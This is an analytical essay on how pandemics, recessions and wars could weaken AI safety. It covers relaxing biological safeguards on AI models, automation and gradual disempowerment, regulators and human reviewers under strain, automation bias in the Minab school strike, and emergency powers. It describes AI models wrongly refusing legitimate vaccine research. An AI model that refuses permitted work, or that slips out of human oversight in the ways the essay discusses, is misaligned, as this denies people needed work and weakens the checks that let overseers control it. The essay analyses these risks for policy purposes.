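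Only one outage has been officially explained this way, so this evidence doesn't show that hurried patching caused all of the week's problems. Patching quickly may also have been the right choice, since a short outage usually does less harm than a successful intrusion. But if a pandemic had kept a third of the engineers at home that month, the same flaws would still have needed patching, with fewer people to test the patches or repair whatever they broke.

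### Biological safeguards in a pandemic

In a future pandemic, the most important waiver may be one that relaxes the safeguards on AI models themselves. Developers train their models to refuse certain questions about dangerous pathogens, and add filters to block answers that might help someone make a biological weapon. But much of the same knowledge is useful for making vaccines. For example, a virologist and a terrorist might both ask which mutations would let a new virus escape antibodies.

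An AI model's mistaken refusal, which would normally waste a scientist's afternoon, might delay a treatment during a pandemic. The developer could then be accused of killing people through its caution, and health ministries would probably join in the criticism. Each step in the hospitals' 2020 decision has a parallel here, including the shift of blame towards whoever is causing the delay.

No pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has yet tested this, and developers wrote their public statements for ordinary conditions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter filters against help with biological and other weapons, it said it had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule this out. It allowed for exemptions for vetted users. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it would not wait for a biological attack before deciding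 how strong its safeguards should be, and it planned to give vetted institutions fuller access for work such as biodefence. Neither company set out a rule for a pandemic.

Scientists have also put safeguards in DNA purchasing and in training data. In 2024 more than a hundred researchers who use AI to design proteins signed a set of commitments, including one to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A developer could make its model more helpful to vaccine researchers while that check stayed in place. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Nobody can lift that restriction simply by deciding to in the first week of an outbreak, because the model would need further training. But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained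 parameters and run it, so a determined user can train it on the missing viruses, for beneficial or harmful purposes.

Access for vetted users looks like the best answer. Like the FDA's narrower waivers, it is limited to certain people and purposes. Its weak point is vetting many applicants quickly. In early 2020, thousands of laboratories switched to COVID-19 work within weeks, many of them with no record of work on dangerous viruses. With that many applications, a developer could make the newcomers wait, approve them with little scrutiny, or relax the filters for everyone. Relaxing the filters would raise the risk of misuse the most, because it would help people who had never applied. A developer that had already approved the main public-health and vaccine laboratories would be under much less pressure to relax them.

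## Recessions and pandemics as a push to automate work

Most of the tools in the previous section helped people do their jobs, but in a crisis employers may also install machines that do the jobs instead. In 2021 the family that runs an Arby's restaurant in Ontario, California, handed its drive-through orders to an AI voice assistant called Tori. The Associated Press' *Do we need humans for that job?* (2021) quotes one family member's explanation: "It doesn't call sick." If many employers reason like this at once, a shock could make a society depend on AI sooner than it otherwise would. There is much less evidence on whether that would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

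### Why firms automate in bursts

To automate a job, a firm has to buy the machine and also stop or slow its work while it reorganises. The disruption is expensive when the firm has many orders, but in a slump staff and equipment are already partly idle, so it loses little by stopping. Managers also start looking for savings when they have no growth to manage, and a firm that is already laying people off can choose those whose work a machine could do.

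Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine costs $500,000, saves $1 million in wages over its life, and halts a production line for eight weeks while engineers install it. In a boom the line earns $100,000 a week, so automating would cost $1.3 million in all, and the firm keeps its workers. In a slump the line earns $40,000 a week, so the total cost falls to $820,000, and the firm buys the machine. But if sales are so poor that the machine would save only $700,000, the firm will wait, and a firm that can't borrow may be unable to buy the machine even when it would save money.

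A pandemic adds another reason to automate, because workers fall ill or have to stay at home. Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?*, built a mathematical model of the American economy to see how this reason compares with the fall in demand. Each firm in the model that has an unfilled job draws a random cost of automating it, and goes ahead if

cost of automating ≤ value of a robot − value of keeping the vacancy open

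Uncertainty about how productive workers will be makes firms prefer robots to people. It also makes households save more and spend less, so firms have less use for robots. With the settings that Leduc and Liu chose, the first effect was larger and automation rose. The option to automate reduced the rise in unemployment by about a third, partly because firms created more vacancies, which are worth more if they can be automated later.

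The result reversed when Leduc and Liu lowered workers' productivity in the model without raising uncertainty, because the recession was then deep enough to discourage firms from buying robots. A real pandemic has both effects, and the model can't show which is larger. Leduc and Liu fitted it to data from 1985 to 2018 and had to assume how much uncertainty COVID-19 would cause.

### Jobs that disappear in recessions

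Economists call a job routine if it consists mainly of tasks that follow set rules, as bookkeeping and assembly work do. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu tracked American employment in routine and other occupations through successive recessions. They found that essentially all the loss of routine jobs since the mid-1980s had occurred in downturns. After the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–9, output recovered but employment lagged, and the lag was in routine occupations. This pattern would be expected if firms automate in bursts, but the study did not measure automation directly, and moving factory work overseas would have the same effect on employment.

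Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, provided more direct evidence of automation. They analysed nearly 100 million online job adverts from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 metropolitan areas of the United States. Because an area's actual job losses might reflect local factors, such as people moving away, they predicted each area's losses from its pre-recession mix of industries and how those industries fared nationally. They then compared an area at the 90th percentile of predicted losses with one at the 10th.

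Job adverts in hard-hit areas became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education and experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for computer or analytical skills. Most of the gap with other areas remained in 2015, long after local unemployment rates had evened out. Hard-hit areas also bought relatively more personal computers, and firms that invested more were more likely to raise their requirements.

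Factory work and other routine manual jobs shrank in hard-hit areas and stayed down. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs fared no worse there than elsewhere, but employers asked for more skill and paid slightly more for it. The 5-point gap is small compared with the national rise in the share of adverts with any education requirement, from 34 to 57 per cent. Hershbein and Kahn compared areas, so they couldn't measure how much of that national rise the recession caused.

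Employers may have become choosier because so many people were looking for work. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020), in *Upskilling*, found that employers raised job requirements more in the states and occupations where the supply of available workers had grown more. Hershbein and Kahn don't think this explains their result, according to *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Hershbein works. Choosy employers should have relaxed their demands once workers became scarce again, and they had no obvious reason to buy more computers. Employers probably both became choosier and adopted more technology, with choosiness mattering more in the early years.

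The strongest evidence against a general rule that recessions trigger automation comes from outside the United States. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. Under such a rule, industries with many routine tasks should have recovered their jobs more slowly once computers had spread. This happened in the United States but not across the developed countries as a whole, where the industries most exposed to robots didn't recover more slowly either. Industries that used a lot of information technology did add jobs more slowly in the first year of a recovery, but not in the second.

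Graetz and Michaels also found that the use of information technology grows faster in good economic times than in bad, in the United States as elsewhere. Hershbein and Kahn's result can still hold, because hard-hit areas could invest more than others while the country as a whole invested less. But it means a recession can slow automation overall while concentrating the job losses in a short period. All these countries had access to much the same machines, so the American pattern must be partly due to American conditions. Graetz and Michaels mention the decline of unions and extended unemployment benefits as possible explanations.

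### Robots after epidemics

*Pandemics and Automation* (Saadi Sedik and Yoo, 2021), the main study of how epidemics affect automation, examines purchases of industrial robots in 18 industries across 40 countries after SARS in 2003, H1N1 flu in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. Four years after an epidemic, firms had installed about 0.7 more robots per thousand employees than they otherwise would have, an increase of roughly a fifth. If firms buy robots at a steady rate, an extra fifth over four years brings automation forward by about ten months. The effect was statistically significant only for epidemics with many cases or deaths, or with a sharp economic downturn.

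There are good reasons to doubt that disease caused the increase. H1N1 accounts for more than half of the epidemic observations and arrived during the financial crisis. When Saadi Sedik and Yoo excluded H1N1, the estimate stayed about the same size but became much less precise. The countries they count as affected by SARS are Germany, Spain, France, Britain, Italy and Sweden. Each had only a handful of cases, which are unlikely to have led manufacturers to buy robots.

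COVID-19 was a far better test of whether crises speed up automation, but the early evidence that it did was weak. Saadi Sedik and Yoo cite a 2020 World Economic Forum survey in which half of large companies expected to automate jobs faster. Yet American imports of industrial robots fell by 3 per cent that year. In May 2021 routine jobs made up 41.4 per cent of American employment, slightly more than the 40.9 per cent expected if their earlier decline had continued. Tech Monitor reported that British adverts for clerical and customer-service work had been falling before the pandemic and picked up after it. Travel bans and quarantine made it harder to install machinery, and when customers returned, many employers needed workers quickly.

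The evidence that Colombia was an exception weakened between two versions of the same study. *Is the Covid-19 pandemic fast-tracking automation in developing countries?* (2022) found that vacancies and salaried jobs fell further in occupations that machines could easily take over than in others, and that the gap lasted until at least August 2021. The journal version, published a year later, found no evidence of a persistent effect. The study also measured how easily jobs could be automated, not whether employers had automated them. *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, a Bank of Canada study that ranks occupations by infection risk and potential for automation, has the same limitation.

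### Whether AI would follow the same pattern

A firm can start using an AI model without importing a machine or closing a production line. Quarantine would not have prevented this, so a future pandemic might speed up the adoption of AI at work even though COVID-19 did little to increase the use of robots. But if firms can adopt AI easily at any time, they have less reason to wait for a slump.

How strongly a recession or pandemic pushes firms to automate depends largely on how many have AI but have not yet reorganised around it. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's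 *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent.

These figures suggest that many firms have given their staff AI tools without changing their jobs much. The theory that automation comes in bursts fits this situation well. Reorganizing work between people and AI agents and dismissing staff who are no longer needed is disruptive, and managers can put it off while business is good. A recession might then push firms to make several years of postponed changes at once. This is an inference from how firms treated earlier technologies, and the figures are equally consistent with firms holding back because AI doesn't yet do enough of what they need.

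Some clerical and sales workers kept their jobs after 2008 partly because computers could do only part of their work. An AI agent that can finish a day's work unaided leaves less for a better-qualified person to take over, so these jobs might decline in the next recession as factory work did in earlier ones.

Workers' share of national income is already unusually low in the United States, where pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026), reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share was below half. The share can fall for many reasons besides AI, such as high profits in industries that employ few people.

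These figures all come from a growing economy, so they can't show what a crisis would do. American output rose at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter, and there has not yet been a deep recession with AI agents this capable on the market. Labour's share would also be a poor guide, since it often rises at the start of a recession, when profits fall faster than wages. A better test would be to repeat Hershbein and Kahn's comparison after the next recession, using records of what firms spent on AI and which tasks they gave it. A financial crisis could also reduce the supply of AI by bankrupting some of the companies that sell it.

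### From automated work to catastrophe

Economists have studied how crises affect automation and reached conflicting results, but nobody has measured whether automation changes the chance of an AI catastrophe. The case for that second link relies on argument, with some evidence for individual steps.

One argument is that firms could come to depend on the AI that replaces their staff. An insurer that automates its claims work can go back only if it can still find and train people to do it. If the insurer later discovers that the system is unsafe, it has to weigh the danger of leaving it on against the harm of processing no claims, which grows as former staff retire or take other jobs. An economy full of such firms might keep running systems that it had good reason to distrust, making loss of control more likely. The job adverts of 2015 offer slight support, because firms that had raised their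 requirements after the recession mostly kept them. But nothing suggests that those firms wanted to reverse the change, so the adverts aren't evidence of how hard that would have been.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that people lose skills. It studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so some other change at the same time may explain the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months among experienced doctors. People who have to notice that an AI system is failing, or take over from it, may be less able to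 do so than when the system was introduced.

Automation could also weaken workers' bargaining power. In another model, from Leduc and Liu's *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2023), the threat of automation is enough to hold wages down even if the employer never automates. A recession would strengthen the threat, since dismissed workers would struggle to find other jobs. During the recovery from COVID-19, by contrast, American employers competed so hard for low-paid workers that about a third of the rise in wage inequality since 1980 disappeared within a few years, as Autor, Dube and McGrew found in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023). A pandemic that leaves employers short of workers can therefore give workers more power, at least until machines can do the work.

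Low wages are far from a catastrophe, and the best-known attempt to connect the two is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can ignore people with fewer consequences. Institutions that keep people in charge lose out to competitors if doing so is slower or more expensive.

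In this account, the losses reinforce one another. Firms that earn their money from AI can spend some of it lobbying for rules that favour more AI. A state that taxes those firms depends less on its citizens' wages and has less reason to listen when they object. Voters might keep their formal rights, but strikes, tax revenue and the loyalty of officials would no longer back them up. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and end in an existential catastrophe. A milder outcome would be a concentration of power, with a small group of owners and officials controlling the machines.

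Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted in a reply on the LessWrong forum that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own systems to warn them and defend their interests. This objection is strong for people who own shares or have political influence, but weaker for a worker whose only asset was labour, because the employer's AI system would also be doing what its user intends. Such a worker would have to rely on voting, though critics can point out that pensioners do well out of democratic politics without working.

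Oil states offer a partial test because their governments need relatively little from taxpayers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil made them more authoritarian. Even oil states need human soldiers and police, so both results are of little use for predicting how a state that could replace them with AI would behave.

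In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect organisations to take decades to absorb AI, with many people moving into jobs supervising it. If they are right, there is time to adapt. But crises would also matter more, because a recession might speed up the organisational change whose slowness, in their view, holds back adoption.

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe could start without a shock, so a crisis would mainly change its timing. If AI adoption responded to a pandemic as robot adoption did in Saadi Sedik and Yoo's study, each stage would come about ten months earlier. That would matter little if the process takes fifty years, but considerably more if it takes five and lawmakers need most of that time to respond.

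Automation may also be easier to oppose when it happens quickly. If firms replace 2 per cent of workers every year for ten years, there is never an obvious moment to object, but voters will notice if firms replace the same number in the two years after a crash. Governments will still depend on those voters at that point, although many of them will be out of work and so unable to strike.

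## Regulators and human checks under strain

Voters who object to something about AI depend on officials to write and enforce rules, and on staff to check what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. A pandemic or recession can weaken these safeguards in three ways. Agencies send their staff to deal with the emergency, or can't send them out at all. Governments suspend or postpone rules to spare firms the cost. People who check AI output have more to check and less time for each item.

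### Inspections in a pandemic

In 2020 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration received 15 per cent more complaints about unsafe workplaces than in a similar period of 2019, but carried out half as many inspections. The Labor Department's inspector general, who reported these figures in February 2021, warned that workers faced more danger as a result. The agency had kept away from many sites to protect its inspectors from infection, and handled more of the complaints remotely. The FDA postponed most of its inspections of foreign drug factories in spring 2020.

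Checks on air pollution held up better. The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found in 2021 that the number of Clean Air Act checks had fallen only slightly nationwide, though the change varied widely between states. Many inspectors had reviewed records instead of visiting sites. An AI regulator could also do much of its work remotely, since testing a model takes a computer and access to the model. Quarantine would therefore disrupt AI oversight less than it disrupts factory inspection.

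Losing staff to other work might do more harm. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) £100 million for two years, less than the major AI companies spend in a week. An office of that size has few specialists to spare, and a government short of people who understand data might borrow them during a pandemic. Nobody knows how well the institute would cope, because Britain set it up in 2023, after the worst of COVID-19.

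### Pollution rules without penalties

On 26 March 2020 the EPA (2020) announced a policy of "enforcement discretion", under which it did not expect to penalise firms that missed routine monitoring, sampling, staff training or reporting, provided it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil and gas companies, had asked for such waivers three days earlier, according to the Bloomberg Law opinion piece *Pandemic is no reason to relax environmental oversight*. An EPA official denied that the agency had suspended the law, saying "I don't have authority to do that" (*EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August*, 2020). Firms still had to obey pollution limits, but a firm that stopped measuring its emissions could exceed those limits without anyone noticing.

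Southern Maryland Chronicle's *How regulators loosened pollution reins during early days of COVID-19* (2020) found that regulators gave dozens of plants around Chesapeake Bay permission to skip monitoring deadlines, file reports late or release more pollutants. Much of this permission came from state officials, who handle most enforcement there. Several states and environmental groups sued the EPA over its own policy of relaxed enforcement, which the agency ended on 31 August.

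To measure the effect, Claudia Persico and a colleague at American University compared counties with many industrial sites on the EPA's register of toxic releases to counties with few, before and after the announcement. Air pollution rose by 13 per cent in counties with six or more such sites, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. Andrew Wheeler, who ran the EPA, said he had not read the study. In an early draft of the study, the counties with more sites also had 39 per cent more COVID-19 cases and a 19 per cent higher daily death rate, according to E&E News' *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*. In the version published in 2021, the figures were 53 per cent for cases and 11 per cent for deaths.

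The rise in pollution is more believable than the effects on disease, which changed greatly between versions. Counties with many factories also have many people who can't work from home, so the virus may have spread faster there for that reason. Even the pollution figure could partly reflect factories that kept running while offices elsewhere closed.

The waiver itself made the question harder to answer. *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting*, from the monitoring group SkyTruth, describes an intern's finding that firms filed fewer pollution reports after the policy began. The firms may have polluted less because business was slow, or they may have stopped reporting. Persico could study the effect only because public air monitors kept working whatever the firms did.

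AI has few equivalents of those monitors. Chatham House observes that regulators mostly learn about the most capable models from developers' own reports or through access that developers grant voluntarily. If a government waived reporting by AI developers for five months, outsiders might never find out what happened in that time.

### Agencies that held firm

The FDA had waived notices for changes to medical software, but it became stricter about vaccines during the same pandemic. In October 2020 it told vaccine makers that it wanted a median of two months' safety data after the last dose before it would authorise emergency use. The White House had resisted this requirement, which ruled out a vaccine before the November election.

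The FDA also reversed a waiver it had issued in March 2020, which let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without its authorisation. In May, after many inaccurate tests had reached the market, it gave commercial makers ten business days to apply for authorisation and submit their data. In June the Federal Reserve stopped large banks from buying back shares and capped their dividends so they would keep money to cover losses. After the 2008 financial crisis, legislatures went further and rewrote much of financial regulation.

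All these agencies already had the powers they used and staff who knew the industry. Laboratories also found the antibody tests' failures quickly, because they could check the tests on blood samples whose antibody status they already knew. An AI regulator with few powers, watching for a fault that might stay hidden for years, would find it harder to resist pressure to relax its rules or to correct a mistaken waiver.

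### The delay of the EU AI Act

The European Union postponed a large part of its main AI law in 2026, even though there was no emergency. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess loans, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus, as Euronews (2025) reported. Parliament and ministers adopted the AI part of the package in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

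The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for systems built into products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason is that companies should have technical standards and guidance before the rules bind them. The standards, which translate broad legal duties into steps a firm can follow, were late. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the law aims to simplify the rules and reduce the burden on business.

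Chatham House attributes the EU's wider retreat to industry pressure, fear of American retaliation and worry about growth. The two explanations are compatible, since a government keen to help industry will readily accept late standards as a reason for delay. If the standards are ready by the next deadline, in 2027, and the EU postpones the rules again, late standards will not explain the new delay.

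The same law also tightened some controls. It bans more uses of AI and gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the law as a general pause. The rules for general-purpose models, including those from the companies that build the most capable ones, kept their original dates, as Tech Jacks Solutions noted in May.

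The delay therefore has little direct effect on the risk of loss of control. It matters more for concentration of power, because the postponed rules also cover AI in law enforcement. Police can use a high-risk system for another 16 months without meeting the Act's requirements for such systems, though other laws still apply.

The EU's delay is only indirect evidence about shocks, because it came from worries about competitiveness that had built up over years, not from a crash or epidemic. It does show that legislators can postpone AI rules within about eight months of a proposal, and that rules not yet in force are easy to postpone because nobody loses a protection they already have. In a deep recession, firms could make the same argument about costs more forcefully. It is unclear whether legislators would then agree to a longer delay or extend it to the rules for frontier developers.

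### Votes and trust after a crisis

A shock can also change who makes the rules. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 developed countries between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent on average (from 10 per cent to 13, for example). Government majorities shrank and parliaments split into more parties. Most of these effects faded within a decade. The paper did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions or after deep slumps with other causes.

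The study does not cover how such parties handle technology, and their views on AI vary. The shrinking majorities are easier to interpret, because a divided parliament struggles to pass any law. This protects strict rules from repeal but also stops legislators from updating weak ones. Many countries have few binding rules for advanced AI, and the technology changes every few months, so deadlock would more often leave gaps in the rules than preserve a safeguard.

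Epidemics seem to have longer-lasting effects. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Cevat Giray Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka, 2020) used Gallup surveys from 2006 to 2018 in about 140 countries to examine whether people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25, when political views tend to form, trusted their government less later in life. People with the heaviest exposure were about 5 percentage points less likely than those with none to have confidence in the national government, and 7 points less likely to believe that elections were honest. Exposure at other ages had no lasting effect on trust. The loss of trust was larger where the government in power during the epidemic had been weak, which suggests that people were judging its performance.

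These figures compare the two extremes, and most people fall between them. The effect is also slow. People who were 20 when COVID-19 arrived are now about 26, and their generation will have the most political influence decades from now. If the most important decisions about AI come in the next few years, a past epidemic will affect them more through the laws and institutions it left behind than through trust.

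Lower trust could weaken AI regulation because few voters can judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous. They have to rely on an agency or a scientist who has tested it. *Revenge of the Experts* (2021), a companion study by the same three economists, found that exposure to an epidemic in early adulthood lowered people's trust in scientists, though not in science itself. A developer that disputed a regulator's warning might find these people easier to persuade.

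Distrust can also produce more rules. Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer reported in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that governments regulate business more heavily in countries where people trust one another less. People there want more regulation even when they think their government is corrupt, because they trust companies even less. After a crisis that discredited both government and companies, voters might therefore demand strict AI laws while doubting the officials who enforce them. Such laws might do little good, since a regulator depends on people to report problems and on courts and legislators to accept its findings.

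### Checking a machine against the clock

Many plans for safe AI rely on a person to approve each important decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. This bias can lead that person to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested how time pressure affects this tendency. They asked 316 people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each patient's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Half the people worked with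 timers on the screen. Some saw the AI's advice before answering, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the advice.

| Help from AI | Timers | Average score | Seconds per patient | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice shown first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice shown first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
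| Own answer first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, the timers raised the share of flawed recommendations they followed from 41 to 59 per cent. They also worked almost twice as fast with the timers. At those speeds, a person would follow about 8 flawed recommendations an hour without the timers and 21 with them. An organisation that used AI to clear a crisis backlog could therefore make many more errors an hour even if the quality of each decision barely changed.

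The table also shows why the organisation might use the AI anyway. Under time pressure, people without help lost 0.15 points, while those who saw the advice first lost only 0.03, so the AI helped most when time was short. Asking people to answer before seeing the advice kept nearly all of that benefit and limited the rise in how often they followed bad advice, but it added 14 seconds per patient. A hospital or ministry could ask its staff to do the same, but it would be tempted to save those seconds in an emergency.

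Other experiments have had mixed results. In an earlier trial with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off for each person and found no clear increase in reliance on flawed advice. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If inspectors or doctors do the same, they could keep rushing after an emergency ends. In contrast, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people rely more on AI advice and get more answers wrong.

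Professionals may do better than volunteers on a website. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate what share of the cells in a tissue image were cancerous, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. In 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the right side of a clinical threshold followed the AI's advice to the wrong side. A ten-second countdown left that rate unchanged but raised the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points, though there were only 19 such cases with the countdown and 19 without. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, and the more experienced ones relied on it less.

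Training may help too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, and then showed them advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. Every trial was timed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Cadets also differ from the public in ways other than training, such as having been selected by the academy.

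Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, a far more common mistake. It can be just as deadly, so someone who overrules a machine in a panic is no better a safeguard than someone who approves whatever it recommends. Kahn and colleagues recount how, in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

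The results may differ partly because of how much effort it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. When approval takes one click and an objection takes a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a strong incentive to approve. Advanced AI makes this harder to fix because an agent may hand over a day's work at once, which nobody can check properly in a minute.

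### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 157 (a United Nations inquiry) to 182 (Iranian state media). A war differs from a pandemic or a financial crash, but this is the most serious recent case in which people had to approve targets very quickly with the help of AI, and what went wrong is disputed.

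The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials blamed old satellite images, faulty intelligence and too much trust in Maven. American databases still listed the site as a military facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst had noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

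According to those officials, some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records. If so, this was the form of automation bias in which people take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. The experiment with the cadets could not test for it, because every wrong answer the AI gave was an explicit recommendation.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added features that check the intelligence on a target for inconsistencies. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*,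 June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had probably made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

Others mainly blame people. Former officials and other sources did so in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which pointed out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. Bad intelligence can kill civilians even when no AI is used. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, holds the Pentagon responsible and compares the strike to earlier American ones, such as the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

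Staffing may have mattered as much as software. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent in recent years, and that the team at the command running the war had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the launch. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a specialist with time to look could probably have found it. But no outside shock forced the cuts, which came before the war, or the pace of the campaign, which its commanders chose.

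The Pentagon's investigators submitted their findings to the command in April, and an official told KEYT that the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Without the findings, outsiders can't tell what Maven displayed about the school, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether a reviewer with another hour would have looked at a newer picture.

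## Emergency powers and control of AI

Hurry and staff shortages can weaken oversight in a crisis, and a state of emergency also removes some checks by law. A government can then act without parliament's consent, restrict people's rights, or order companies to do things it could not normally require. These powers can save lives in an epidemic or a flood, but they could also help a ruler concentrate power, especially if AI systems carried out orders that officials would have refused. Several American politicians now want emergency powers to shut down a dangerous AI system.

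### How a state of emergency works

About 90 per cent of the world's constitutions have rules for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the book *State of Emergency: An Economic Analysis*. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 governments declared one on health grounds during COVID-19. Most constitutions with emergency rules let the executive suspend rights such as free movement, public assembly and striking. Many also let the head of state issue decrees or let the police search homes without a warrant.

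Constitutions differ on what counts as an emergency. By 2017, 38 per cent of those with emergency rules named disasters as a ground, up from 7 per cent in 1950, but only 8 per cent named economic emergencies. An earthquake or a flood therefore gives a government a clearer constitutional route to these powers than a banking crisis does. (The chapter doesn't count powers that parliaments grant through ordinary laws, which may cover a banking crisis.)

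In 81 per cent of these constitutions, the head of state can declare an emergency. About 56 per cent require another body, most often the legislature, to approve the declaration. Only 36 per cent set a time limit and require the legislature to approve any extension. In the Roman Republic, emergency powers expired after six months.

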